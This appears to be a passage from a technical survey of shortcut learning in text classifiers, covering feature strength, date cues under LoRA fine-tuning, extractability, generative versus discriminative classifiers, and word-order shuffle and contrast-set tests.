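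Language was among the strongest features, along with leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest. In one test of emotional tone against lying, the researcher used a calm passage that claimed, among other things, that underground clockwork engines cause the tides. Every sentence was false, but the classifier labeled the passage by its tone, with log-odds of 5.6, or about 270 to 1. A lie detector could fail in the same way if the false statements in its training data also sound more emotional than the true ones.

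The rankings carried over to four other models of up to 32 billion parameters, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 for probes and 0.82 to 0.92 for fine-tuning. The correlation between probes and fine-tuning was only 0.63. A probe's strengths mostly follow the size of the activation shift, as the calculation above predicts, while fine-tuned models responded to short planted strings far more than the strings' activation shifts would suggest. The shift at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, predicted fine-tuning better, with a correlation of 0.85, so it is the more useful measurement for forecasting a fine-tuned classifier.

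A single strength score per feature does not fully predict which feature a model learns. A model fine-tuned to distinguish confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned mood, but one fine-tuned to distinguish confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones learned confidence. When two features were nearly equal in strength, about 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave almost every text the same label, and retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model learned.

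The researcher reports that AI agents ran most of the experiments and that nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researcher thinks at least one conclusion is more likely than not to be wrong, but gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. The main worry is the generated passages, which were only spot-checked. A model writing to instructions may also express some features more uniformly than people do, which could make those features seem stronger than they are.

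### Naming or exaggerating the intended feature

The same experiment tested two ways to help a weaker feature. One was to describe the intended feature in the prompt and tell the model to ignore everything else. This moved the fine-tuned model towards the named feature in a large majority of contests, including most of those the feature had been losing. On Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model, it worked even when the intended feature was lying. The probe's results hardly changed, although the instruction came before the passage and could have affected how the model processed it. The activations on the passage barely changed, so the instruction altered the model's answer while having little effect on its representation of the text.

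The other way was to exaggerate the weaker feature, such as by making every sentence of a false passage an absurd lie. This moved the fine-tuned model by an average of 3.7 in log-odds, enough to reverse 58% of the near ties but not the decisive contests. The probe moved by 0.22, and only one of its 663 contests reversed. A fine-tuned model is thus easier to steer than a probe when the correlation in the data can't be removed.

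### One date in a film review

Strong cues are often leftovers from data collection, such as dates or HTML tags. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained one model with a date inserted at a random place in every class 0 text, and another with dates in the class 1 texts instead. When they then inserted a date into all 25,000 test texts, the first model assigned 24,686 of them to class 0 and the second assigned 24,488 to class 1. A model trained without dates had split the texts 14,003 to 10,997.

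In the training data, a date occurred in only one class, so it predicted the class perfectly. The test data removed this link completely. This is an extreme case, but it shows that one short string can outweigh the rest of the text.

The researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheaper form of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves each weight matrix W unchanged and learns a correction to it:

W′ = W + BA.

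If W is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k. The rank r limits how many independent directions the correction can use. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA adjusts 524,288 at rank 64 and 8,192 at rank 1.

In other runs, only a share q of the class received dates. A date is decisive evidence at any share, because it occurs in only one class, but the weight of a missing date depends on q. By the log-odds formula, a missing date changes the log-odds of the marked class by log(1 − q), which is −0.29 at a share of 25%, −0.69 at 50% and −1.39 at 75%. A model that learns this will misclassify more of the undated texts in that class.

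Mateos Salles and colleagues compared ranks by subtracting accuracy on clean test texts from accuracy on test texts with dates in the same class as in training. With one date per marked text, this gap widened on their smallest model as the rank rose, especially when at least half the class had dates. When they marked half the class and inserted dates equal to 10% of each marked text's length, the gap instead narrowed as the rank rose. On IMDB film reviews, the same model's gap fell from 20.1 points at rank 1 to 7.0 at rank 64.

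Mateos Salles (2026), in *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, offers an informal explanation of how rank affects which cue a model learns. An inserted date shifts the representation in roughly one direction, so even a rank-1 correction can use it, whereas the content of a review needs several directions. On this account, extra rank strengthens the shortcut if the date is enough to fit the training data, and otherwise helps the model learn the content. But in both settings compared, half of the marked class has no date, so the date alone cannot fit the training data.

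The gap measure may explain part of the reversal. A model cannot gain more from dates than its error rate on clean texts, so one that classifies clean reviews well must have a small gap, even if a date inserted into a review of the wrong class would change its prediction. Llama-3-8B's gaps of under one point on IMDB therefore don't show that it ignored the dates. With light marking, the upward trend in the gap as rank increases also varies by token. On the larger of two Snowflake models, the gap grew with rank for country names (0.7 to 3.0 points) and HTML tags (0.7 to 2.8) but shrank slightly for dates (4.2 to 3.6).

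The problem also occurs without LoRA. Full fine-tuning of five models on IMDB produced gaps of 1.5 to 14.8 points. Changing the LoRA rank does not dependably prevent the problem, and a builder who suspects that a model relies on a cue should test it on examples where that cue appears in the wrong class.

### Why easily extracted features come first

Researchers had earlier found this kind of preference in image models. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes work by Hermann and Lampinen (2020) in which networks trained on two equally predictive features usually came to represent the one that a linear classifier could read more easily from the untrained network. Some networks even relied on a feature that was linearly related to the label over a more predictive one that was nonlinearly related.

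Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) developed a similar explanation for text in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*. A probe can recover who did what to whom from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy, yet BERT does not use this information after fine-tuning on MultiNLI. It treats "the lawyer followed the judge" as entailing "the judge followed the lawyer" because the two sentences share all their words. The paper proposed that two quantities predict whether a fine-tuned model uses a feature: how easily a classifier can extract it from the pretrained model, and how much evidence the training data contains against the competing cue.

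They measured extractability by description length, the number of bits it takes to send a feature's labels to someone who already has the representations. They divided the data into blocks and trained a classifier on the earlier blocks to predict the labels in the next one. Sending each label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the classifier gave it. That block then joins the training data, and the process repeats. A feature that the classifier learns from few examples has a short description.

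Their first experiment used a small network and sequences of ten numbers. The cue was the presence of the number 2, with a description length of about 0.4 thousand bits. The intended feature varied:

| Intended feature | Description length (thousand bits) |
|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 0.29 |
| It begins with a repeated number | 175.74 |
| It has a repeated number anywhere, side by side | 242.20 |
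| Its first and last numbers match | 397.64 |

Lovering and colleagues started with 200,000 training sequences in which the cue and the intended feature always occurred together. They then replaced some of the sequences with counterexamples, which had the cue but not the feature. When the feature was "contains a 1", replacing 0.1% of the data, or 200 sequences, was enough to eliminate the errors. When the feature was a match between the first and last numbers, the network still failed even with counterexamples making up a large share of the data.

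They repeated the test with T5, BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and an older type of network on 20 datasets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Relative extractability again correlated with how well the models avoided the cue. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports that models also prefer more extractable features when trained with a reward instead of labels. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) points out that the measure is harder to extend to prompted models.

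Extractability also depends on pretraining. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) found that when the fine-tuning data fits both linguistic and surface features, RoBERTa comes to prefer the linguistic ones only after a great deal of pretraining. A model can represent a grammatical distinction after much less pretraining than it needs to use that distinction in fine-tuning.

### How many counterexamples change the outcome

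A few exceptions to a cue may have little influence on what a model learns, because they add little to the training loss. Suppose a balanced task has two labels, and the cue gives the right label for 99.9% of the training texts. A model that ignores the text has a cross-entropy of log 2, or 0.693. A model that uses only the cue, with confidence that matches its accuracy, has a cross-entropy of 0.008. Learning the intended feature can then reduce the loss by at most another 0.008, about 1% of the reduction from using the cue. If the cue is wrong for 10% of the texts, it leaves a loss of 0.325, so learning the intended feature can reduce the loss much more.

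The number of exceptions can matter as well as their share. The feature-strength experiment added texts in which the features disagreed and labelled them by the weaker one. The effect of these texts depended on their number, not their share of the training set. This suggests that adding more ordinary examples does not cancel the benefit of a fixed set of exceptions. However, a handful of exceptions may be too few to reveal a general rule, because a large model can memorise them.

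Exceptions of one type may not protect a classifier against the opposite type. The researcher added one whole cell of the grid to the training data, such as English code labelled as code, and tested on the remaining cell, Spanish prose. The classifier labelled the remaining cell correctly in 69% of the pairs. It failed systematically once the stronger feature led by more than about 12.7 in log-odds, and most of those failures involved behaviours such as lying.

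### Larger models and longer training

Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) reported more encouraging results in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, which studied word overlap, the cue in the example of the lawyer and the judge. They fine-tuned each model six times on MultiNLI and reported the median results on HANS, a diagnostic set in which the hypothesis uses words from the premise. The hypothesis follows from the premise, as overlap would suggest, in only half of the pairs.

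| Model | Passes over the training data | Accuracy on MultiNLI (%) | Accuracy where overlap is right (%) | Accuracy where overlap is wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9 | 91.1 | 27.6 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9 | 99.4 | 9.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1 | 98.0 | 76.8 |
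| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8 | 99.8 | 81.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 |

Training RoBERTa-base for longer raised its accuracy by 67 points on the pairs where overlap misleads, but by only 1.2 points on in-distribution data. Stopping when the ordinary validation score levelled off would have left the model relying on the shortcut. Bandel and colleagues suggest that larger models learn better from rare kinds of text. In support, they found that larger pretrained models outperformed smaller ones by much more on improbable sentences than on probable ones.

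Their measure of reliance, the difference between the last two columns, can make a model look better than it is. BERT-base's difference fell from 93.7 to 18.5 points, but its average accuracy over the two halves of HANS rose only from 50.5% to 52.8%. It no longer labeled almost every pair as entailment, but it hadn't learned to tell the two kinds of pair apart. RoBERTa-large, which averaged 96%, clearly had learned to distinguish them.

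The benefits were also smaller on other tasks. In paraphrase detection, six passes through the training data raised RoBERTa-large's score on the pairs where overlap misleads from 19.0% to 23.9%. Longer training made almost no difference to ELECTRA, another pretrained model, in judging whether a passage answers a question, although the larger version of ELECTRA did better than the smaller one. Bandel and colleagues caution that they studied only one cue and used models that were already old when the paper appeared.

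Later results do not support a general rule that larger models avoid the problem. When dates made up 10% of the marked texts, Mateos Salles and colleagues' smallest model still had gaps of 4.3 to 5.3 points after 30,000 training steps. Mistral-Small, with 24 billion parameters, had a gap of 12.3 points on IMDB, so it must have misclassified at least 12.3% of the clean reviews, which is poor for a model of its size. In the feature-strength experiment, increasing model size from 1.7 to 27 billion parameters strengthened the harmfulness feature considerably under fine-tuning but helped the lying and sycophancy features less.

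The training data probably accounts for much of the difference. Less than 0.1% of MultiNLI pairs contradict the overlap rule, but a larger model or a longer training run can learn more from them. In the date experiments, no training text of the other class contains a date, so even a better learner gets no evidence against relying on the date. Larger models and longer training are worth trying when the data includes exceptions. Without exceptions, their effect depends on what the model already represents and can't be judged from a low training loss.

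### Do generative classifiers escape the problem?

Most classifiers are discriminative, meaning they estimate the probability of a label given the text, P(y | x). A generative classifier estimates the probability of the text given each label, P(x | y), and chooses the label with the largest P(x | y)P(y). To build one from a language model, one puts a special label token before each training text, trains the model to predict the text, and scores a new text once under each label.

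Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, argue that generative classifiers are less likely than discriminative ones to rely on shortcuts. Once a discriminative model classifies most texts confidently from a cue, those texts contribute almost nothing to the gradient, the signal that changes the weights, and the model tends to memorise the exceptions. A generative model must predict every word, so it keeps learning after it has found a cue. In their measurements on texts, the discriminative model's gradients on the majority examples soon vanished, while the generative model's did not. Theoretical work gives a related reason why discriminative models use shortcuts: on separable data, training favours the solution with the largest margin between classes, and that solution can put weight on a cue even when the intended feature is sufficient.

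Their only text benchmark was CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, in which mentions of groups such as Muslims or black people correlate with the label. They reported worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any combination of label and identity group. The generative classifier scored 61.4% on its worst group, against 53.3% for a standard discriminative one, but its overall accuracy was much lower, at 79.8% against 90.6%.

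*Generative vs Discriminative* (Kasa, Raavi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite on the same dataset. The figures below are for models trained from scratch, except in the last column.

| Worst-group accuracy on CivilComments (%) | 3.3M parameters | 30.3M | 120.4M | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, discriminative | 38.1 | 43.3 | 42.2 | 44.8 |
| GPT-2, generative | 0.0 | 27.1 | 36.7 | 32.8 |
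| GPT-2, label after the text | 3.8 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 40.6 |

The zero should not count as evidence of a shortcut, because that model's overall accuracy of 88.6% and F1 score of 0.833 are exactly what a classifier gets by calling every comment non-toxic. Li and colleagues' generative classifier has an overall accuracy below 88.6%. It probably labelled many more comments toxic, which by itself could raise accuracy on toxic comments about a particular group. They report that generative models do better on the worst group at a given overall accuracy, which partly answers this objection, but both teams' comparisons would be easier to judge with matched decision thresholds.

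Kasa and colleagues also rewrote film reviews in the style of Shakespeare or of young internet users. In the training set with the strongest correlation, 90% of the reviews had the style that went with their sentiment. After training on that set, the generative model's accuracy in its worst group was close to zero, while BERT's was about 27%. Because the two models also differ in architecture and pretraining, the team compared two small networks of nearly equal size (17,410 and 18,440 parameters) on synthetic data. The generative network again relied more on the cue. The team attributes this to generative models learning everything typical of a class, including the cue, and so assigning low probability to examples of the class that lack it.

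Synthetic experiments by Li and colleagues help reconcile the two papers. They compared logistic regression with linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative classifier that fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class. When the intended feature varied little within a class, linear discriminant analysis put almost no weight on the cue after as few as 16 examples. When they made the intended feature four times as variable, linear discriminant analysis did worse than logistic regression both in and out of distribution. Kasa and colleagues add that linear discriminant analysis has an advantage on data that fits its assumptions exactly.

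Putting the label after the text does not reliably solve the problem either. The model still learns to predict the words, but it classifies in a single step, like a discriminative model. This arrangement beat BERT at two of the four sizes in the table. However, when Li and colleagues kept the architecture fixed, worst-group accuracy was 35.4% with this arrangement and 35.7% without the word prediction, so the advantage over BERT may come from the architecture. Generative classifiers therefore need the same tests for cues as other classifiers.

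## Testing whether the classifier uses word order

A classifier that only counts words gives the same answer however the words are arranged. A developer can test a trained model by shuffling the words in each test text and counting how many predictions change. If many change, the model is not a pure bag-of-words classifier. If few change, the model may be ignoring word order, but it may also be inferring the original order from the words or hardly using the shuffled text.

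### A pair that depends on who chased whom

*Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues, 2021) gives two sentences with the same words and opposite meanings: "The scared mouse chased the hungry cat" and "The hungry cat chased the scared mouse". The table shows how three idealised classifiers would answer if the first sentence were the premise of an NLI pair.

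| Hypothesis | Correct answer | Only counts words | Uses order, answers erratically without it | Uses order, assumes the likeliest one if scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mouse chased the cat | Follows | Follows | Follows | Follows |
| The cat chased the mouse | Does not follow | Follows | Does not follow | Does not follow |
| cat the chased mouse the | None | Follows | Varies | Does not follow |

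Swapping the two nouns produces a new sentence with a known answer, so it immediately exposes the word counter. The scrambled hypothesis has no correct answer, and what we can learn from it depends on the premise. Here, the premise has the mouse chasing the cat. Cats usually chase mice, so the last classifier reads the scrambled words as saying that the cat chased the mouse, and its answer changes. If the premise had the cat chasing the mouse, this classifier would keep its answer, just as the word counter does. Most test sentences describe the more likely event, so shuffling them cannot distinguish these two classifiers. Even with the unusual premise, a model might copy the word order from the premise, so one pair is not enough.

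### Running the test

The procedure below is based on Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, with a replacement control added.

1. Collect labelled test texts that the classifier gets right, with equal numbers from each class.
2. Choose the unit to shuffle, such as words, short runs of words, or sentences.
3. Make about ten random orders of each text, discarding any that match the original. If the task has two inputs, shuffle one at a time.
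4. Calculate the share of predictions that stay the same, averaged over all the orders.
5. Replace the words instead of reordering them, using words of similar frequency from other texts, and calculate the share again.

The first step matters because shuffling can turn a wrong prediction into a right one by accident, which hides some of the losses. Balanced classes also give a clear floor. If a two-class model responds to every scrambled text with the same label, it keeps 50% of its predictions. Pham and colleagues therefore score sensitivity to order as

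s = (100 − p) / (100 − b),

where p is the percentage of predictions kept and b is the percentage expected by chance. If a two-class model keeps 75.7%, s is 24.3/50, or 0.49, so shuffling has removed about half of its lead over chance.

The replacement control checks that the model uses the shuffled words. In an NLI pair, for example, the model may predict the label from the intact hypothesis even when the premise is scrambled. If replacing the premise's words changes no more predictions than reordering them, the model was hardly using the premise, so shuffling it can't show whether the model uses word order. If replacement changes far more predictions, which words appear matters more than their order.

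Shuffling longer runs of words makes the test milder because it keeps more phrases such as "not bad" intact. On RTE, a small entailment dataset, Pham and colleagues' models kept 75.7% of their correct predictions when single words moved, 81.9% when pairs moved together and 85.2% when runs of three did. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) uses more selective edits in five languages, such as shuffling only the content words or swapping a word with one that depends on it grammatically.

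Small local shuffles are a weak test of whether a model uses word order. Han and Ji (2025), in *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization*, moved 5% of the tokens in a question-answering test over short distances, and accuracy fell from 42.5% to 42.3%. Even with half the tokens moved, it was 37.4%. Shuffling the pieces that a tokeniser splits rare words into destroys the words as well as their order. Scrambling letters, as Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025) did in *Word Form Matters*, tests whether a model can recognise a damaged word rather than whether it uses word order.

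### Kept predictions and rebuilt sentences

Pham and colleagues tested classifiers based on BERT and two of its early successors on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. On five two-class tasks, the classifiers kept between 76% and 89% of their correct predictions after the words in one sentence were fully shuffled, and their average confidence hardly changed.

The exception was CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. The classifiers kept only 50.7% there because they labelled most of the shuffled sentences unacceptable. This lowered their accuracy against the original labels, but it is the right judgement of a scrambled sentence. These models could therefore use word order when the training task required it.

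Pham and colleagues also swapped two random nouns in each sentence, and the classifiers kept 86% to 98% of their predictions on the same five tasks. This is weaker evidence of a defect than it seems, because the researchers scored the swapped sentences against the original labels, and swapping two nouns in a film review seldom changes whether it is favourable.

Whitammer and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on ordinary text and tested it on three versions of the GLUE data: the original, a random shuffle, and one whose word order a search had reconstructed without access to the original. The search starts from a random arrangement of the words. It then repeatedly cuts the sentence at several points and rearranges the pieces, keeping the new order if GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, gives it a higher probability. It stops when it finds no more improvements.

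| Task | Correct predictions kept, Pham and colleagues (%) | Accuracy, original order (%) | Accuracy, random order (%) | Accuracy, rebuilt order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (MultiNLI) | not tested | 83.7 | 65.5 | 79.4 |
| Entailment (RTE) | 75.7 | 64.8 | 56.5 | 64.8 |
| Does a passage answer a question? (QNLI) | 89.4 | 90.7 | 74.8 | 86.4 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 83.9 | 83.6 | 73.1 | 81.0 |
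| Sentiment (SST-2) | 84.0 | 91.9 | 80.7 | 86.0 |

The last three columns come from Whitammer and colleagues, who concluded that trained models need word order to perform well. Their numbers are mostly consistent with Pham and colleagues' result, although their conclusion sounds like the opposite. A sentiment classifier that scores 91.9% and keeps 84% of its correct predictions after shuffling will score at least 77% on shuffled reviews, and Whitammer and colleagues measured 80.7%. The QNLI loss is larger than expected from the first column, probably because Whitammer and colleagues reordered both inputs while Pham and colleagues changed only the question.

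On MultiNLI, where guessing gives about 33% accuracy, putting the words in random order removed 36% of BERT's lead over chance, but the rebuilt order removed only 9%. The search rebuilt the order using only the words, so the words must contain most of the information that BERT failed to use when they were scrambled. BERT had learned from ordered text and handled disordered text badly, so a drop in accuracy after shuffling doesn't prove that the task needs word order.

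Word order can often be inferred from the words alone because most sentences have only one likely arrangement. Whitammer and colleagues had GPT-2 score all 5,040 possible orders of seven consecutive words, given the text before them, and the true order ranked first 83% of the time. Longer sentences leave more room for error. In one example, the original sentence said that an essay by Mao Zedong furthered the thesis of Marx and Lenin, but the rebuilt version said that Marx and Lenin's essay furthered Mao's thesis. A classifier asked who had influenced whom would get this wrong.

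The experiment also doesn't show that BERT rebuilds sentences internally, since GPT-2 did the rebuilding. Kang, He and colleagues (2026) tested reconstruction directly in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* by scrambling four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean that have only one accepted order. Without examples or step-by-step reasoning, twelve language models restored between 12% and 31% of the expressions, though they often explained the meaning correctly. Reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate from 20% to 62%. A model can evidently understand the general meaning of scrambled text without recovering its exact order, so asking it to restore a sentence is a poor test of how it classified one.

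### One hundred orders of an NLI pair

In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) shuffled the words in the premise and hypothesis of each NLI pair in 100 ways, leaving no word in its original position. RoBERTa-large gave the correct label for at least one of the 100 orders in 98.7% of the MultiNLI pairs. This much-quoted figure is little evidence of whether the model uses word order, because a model that guessed at random among the three labels would also be right at least once for practically every pair. The chance of 100 wrong guesses is (2/3)^100, or about 2 in a billion billion.

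For pairs that RoBERTa labelled correctly in their original order, it also chose the correct label for an average of 70.7% of the shuffled versions. For pairs it originally got wrong but labelled correctly in at least one shuffled order, the average was 38.3%. A pure bag-of-words model would score 100% and 0%, because shuffling could never change its answer. RoBERTa was therefore sensitive to word order, though shuffling usually didn't change its correct answers. InferSent, an older network, scored 84.2% on the first measure, closer to a bag-of-words model.

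RoBERTa may also have partly reconstructed the sentences. It did better on shuffled sentences in which words happened to land near the parts of speech that usually surround them, a pattern that the older networks did not show. Two NLI experts labelled 200 scrambled pairs and scored 58% and 38%. However, the sample contained only pairs that RoBERTa had labelled correctly, so the comparison heavily favours the model.

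Sinha and colleagues then trained RoBERTa to be as uncertain as possible about shuffled pairs. Its accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI text barely changed (90.5% before, 90.8% after), while the share of pairs it labeled correctly in at least one shuffled order fell from 98.4% to 32.8%. The new model would look far more sensitive to order in a shuffle test. But it may only have learned to detect scrambled text, because nothing in the added training rewarded it for using order better in normal sentences. So a model that keeps few of its predictions on shuffled text may still not use word order to work out who did what to whom.

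### Shuffling the training text

In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) pretrained RoBERTa on sentences with the words in random order, then fine-tuned it on ordinary text. Its accuracy was on average only 3.3 points below that of a normally pretrained model. On PAWS, a paraphrase test built partly by swapping words, it scored 89.7%, compared with 94.5% for the normally pretrained model.

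Another pretraining corpus, made of words drawn independently according to their frequency, served as a form of replacement control. The model pretrained on it was 18 points worse on average than the normal one, so pretraining depended much more on which words occur together than on their order.

The finished classifiers may still have used word order, since they had ordered text to learn from during fine-tuning. When the researchers shuffled the fine-tuning text as well and tested on normal sentences, accuracy barely fell on QNLI and on a test of duplicate questions, but it fell markedly on PAWS, RTE and CoLA. For those last three tasks, the models had evidently been learning to use order from the fine-tuning examples.

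The pretraining shuffle was also incomplete. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, point out that words were shuffled before the tokeniser split them into pieces, so the pieces of each word stayed together in the right order. A logistic regression on the shuffled model's activations correctly identified which of two words came first in a normal sentence 72% of the time, compared with 80% for the normal model and 50% for one with no information about position.

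Ravishankar and colleagues then tried harder tasks. The shuffled model was less than two points behind on two of them, but 8.1 points behind on average on a more context-sensitive group. One task in that group uses sentences such as "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him." To work out who "he" is, a reader has to know who explained the theory to whom, which the words don't show without their order.

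### Why ordinary sentences hide the use of order

Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, trained probes to tell from BERT's activations whether a noun was the subject or the object of a verb. In "The chef chopped the onion", the words alone suggest the answer, so the researchers also tested sentences with the nouns swapped, such as "The onion chopped the chef". In BERT's later layers, the probes distinguished "onion" as a subject from "onion" as an object, although both sentences have the same words.

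They then scrambled sentences, moving no word more than two places. The probes still did well on nouns in their expected roles but fell close to chance on nouns in unexpected ones. An average over ordinary text would have hidden most of this loss, because expected roles are much more common. A shuffle test should therefore include a group of sentences in which the words suggest the wrong roles, and report the results for that group separately.

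### A task that hardly needs order

For some tasks, removing word order lowers a classifier's accuracy only slightly, even when the classifier can adapt to its absence. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to identify which of five chat models had written a text, a task where guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Text used for training and testing | Accuracy (%) |
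|---|---|
| Original responses | 97.1 |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1 |
| Words also shuffled | 88.9 |
| Letters shuffled | 39.1 |

Word order accounts for the drop from 95.1% to 88.9%, since the first drop comes from removing punctuation and formatting. Logistic regression on TF-IDF features scored 85.5%, though its features included adjacent word pairs, which preserve a little order. The models differ in how often they use words and phrases such as "certainly", "according to" and even "the".

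Unlike the classifiers in the earlier tests, these were trained on shuffled text. The 88.9% result is therefore a words-only baseline with a stronger model, and it doesn't show how much the 97.1% classifier relies on word order. Word choice helps identify a model, so relying on vocabulary is reasonable here unless someone asks one model to imitate another's typical phrases.

### Scrambled reasoning traces

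Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, shuffled models' own reasoning. They collected the reasoning that three models wrote before answering difficult problems, altered it, and gave it back to the same models with the question. They also added an opening such as "Thus, the answer is", so that the model had to answer at once. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers.

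| Task and model | Original trace | Words shuffled | Random words | No trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, OLMo-3.1-32B | 78.0 | 77.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Maths, GPT-OSS-120B | 91.3 | 62.2 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Maths, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.7 | 89.7 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| Code, OLMo-3.1-32B | 55.9 | 0.3 | 14.8 | 7.6 |
| Code, GPT-OSS-120B | 50.3 | 31.1 | 21.3 | 21.8 |
| Code, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.5 | 27.2 | 20.6 | 0.0 |

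Chen and colleagues report that word shuffling "retains 62%–89% accuracy" on maths. These percentages are the accuracies after shuffling, not shares of the original accuracy. Two of the models lost almost no accuracy, while GPT-OSS kept about 68% of its original accuracy (62.2/91.3). Shuffling tokens instead of words reduced maths accuracy to between 1% and 16%.

The test also shows only that a model can pick out an answer from a jumble of words, not that it can carry out the steps of a solution in any order. A maths trace usually states the answer, often several times, so the model only has to find it. When the researchers masked the answer wherever it appeared but left the order intact, GPT-OSS's score fell from 91.3% to 73.3%.

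The random-word control shows that the content of the trace matters, but it may have removed more than the researchers intended. They say they sampled the replacement words from the word frequencies of the reasoning chain. If they had sampled from each trace separately, an answer stated five times would still have appeared in more than 99% of cases. The near-zero scores suggest that they sampled from many traces pooled together, in which case the control usually deleted the answer.

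The other tasks depend more on order. In code, shuffling the words lowered every model's score by at least 19 points, probably because the traces contain draft programs that scrambling destroys. On graduate-level science questions, it lowered scores by 9 to 16 points. Even moving whole lines, which Chen and colleagues describe as nearly harmless in every domain, lowered code scores by 2 to 10 points. A model's robustness to shuffling on one task is therefore no evidence that it is robust on another.

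### What each outcome supports

Shuffling the words gives one number, and how to interpret it depends on the replacement control, the results of role swaps with known answers, and whether the classifier was trained on shuffled text.

| Outcome | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|
| A classifier trained and tested on shuffled text does almost as well as one trained and tested on ordered text. | The task hardly needs order. A classifier trained on ordered text may still use it. |
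| A finished classifier keeps its answers after shuffling but not after word replacement. It also keeps them after role swaps that change the correct label. | The model ignores order in texts of this kind. |
| The classifier keeps its answers when ordinary sentences are out of order and handles role swaps correctly. On scrambled sentences with unusual roles, its answers fit the likeliest order instead of the true one. | The model uses order, and probably reconstructs a plausible one when it is missing. |
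| The classifier loses many answers after shuffling, but recovers most of them when a search rebuilds the order from the words. | The model needs text in a sensible order, but the words contain most of the information the task requires. |
| The classifier keeps its answers after both shuffling and word replacement. | The model hardly uses the altered text, so the test cannot show whether it uses order. |

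## Testing inputs where the cue and the correct answer disagree

Shuffle tests are hard to interpret because scrambled text often has no correct answer. A more direct test uses readable inputs on which the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. For example, an NLI classifier that predicts entailment whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis will predict that "The doctor near the actor danced" entails "The actor danced", while a classifier that correctly identifies who danced will not.

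The test also needs inputs on which the two rules agree. A classifier that never predicts entailment gets every pair like the one above right and fails only on pairs where entailment is correct.

### Four ways to build the inputs

| Construction | How it works | Cost | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | A program fills sentence patterns with words from a list. | Design work at the start, then almost nothing per item | Which sentence pattern causes the errors |
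| Contrast sets | An expert makes a small edit to a real test item that changes its correct label. | Expert time for every item | Whether the model responds to changes that matter |
| Label-preserving edits | A person or a language model changes the cue and leaves the correct label alone. | Cheap to generate, but the meaning needs checking | How far one named cue moves the prediction |
| Adversarial collection | People write new items until a model gets one wrong. | Many attempts per item, and a model to write against | Errors that nobody predicted, but not their cause |

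Contrast sets, which Gardner, Artzi and colleagues introduced under that name in 2020, often change the correct label but keep the cue. For example, an editor might change "fewer than ten rooms" to "more than ten rooms". A model that relies on the unchanged words wrongly keeps its answer. If an edit changes the cue but not the correct label, a model that relies on the cue wrongly changes its answer.

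Scoring therefore has to reward stability in one kind of test and penalize it in the other. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) recommends using unit swaps and quantifier changes as permanent tests and grading answers against the changed task, not the original. A stricter score counts a pair as correct only if the model gets both the original and the edited version right. With two labels, random guessing then scores 25%, and a model that ignores the edit scores zero.

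PAWS is a paraphrase-detection dataset of 108,463 sentence pairs. Nearly all the pairs share most of their words, so word overlap is little help in identifying the paraphrases. Some pairs were made by swapping words, such as "flights from Paris to Rome" and "flights from Rome to Paris". Others were made by translating sentences into another language and back, which tends to preserve the meaning. People then checked the grammar and the labels. According to *KurdSTS* (2025), which describes a Kurdish adaptation, training on PAWS raised BERT's accuracy on pairs with high word overlap from under 40% to 85%.

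Results on adversarially collected items are harder to interpret. In ANLI, an NLI dataset built in three rounds, annotators wrote hypotheses to fool a trained model. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT models to avoid shortcuts. These models scored about 84% on MultiNLI but only 23% to 30% on the three rounds of ANLI, where guessing would give about 33%. The ANLI scores are so low partly because the annotators were looking for pairs that a similar model got wrong. A low score on ANLI shows that a model has weaknesses, but not which ones.

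### Word overlap in HANS

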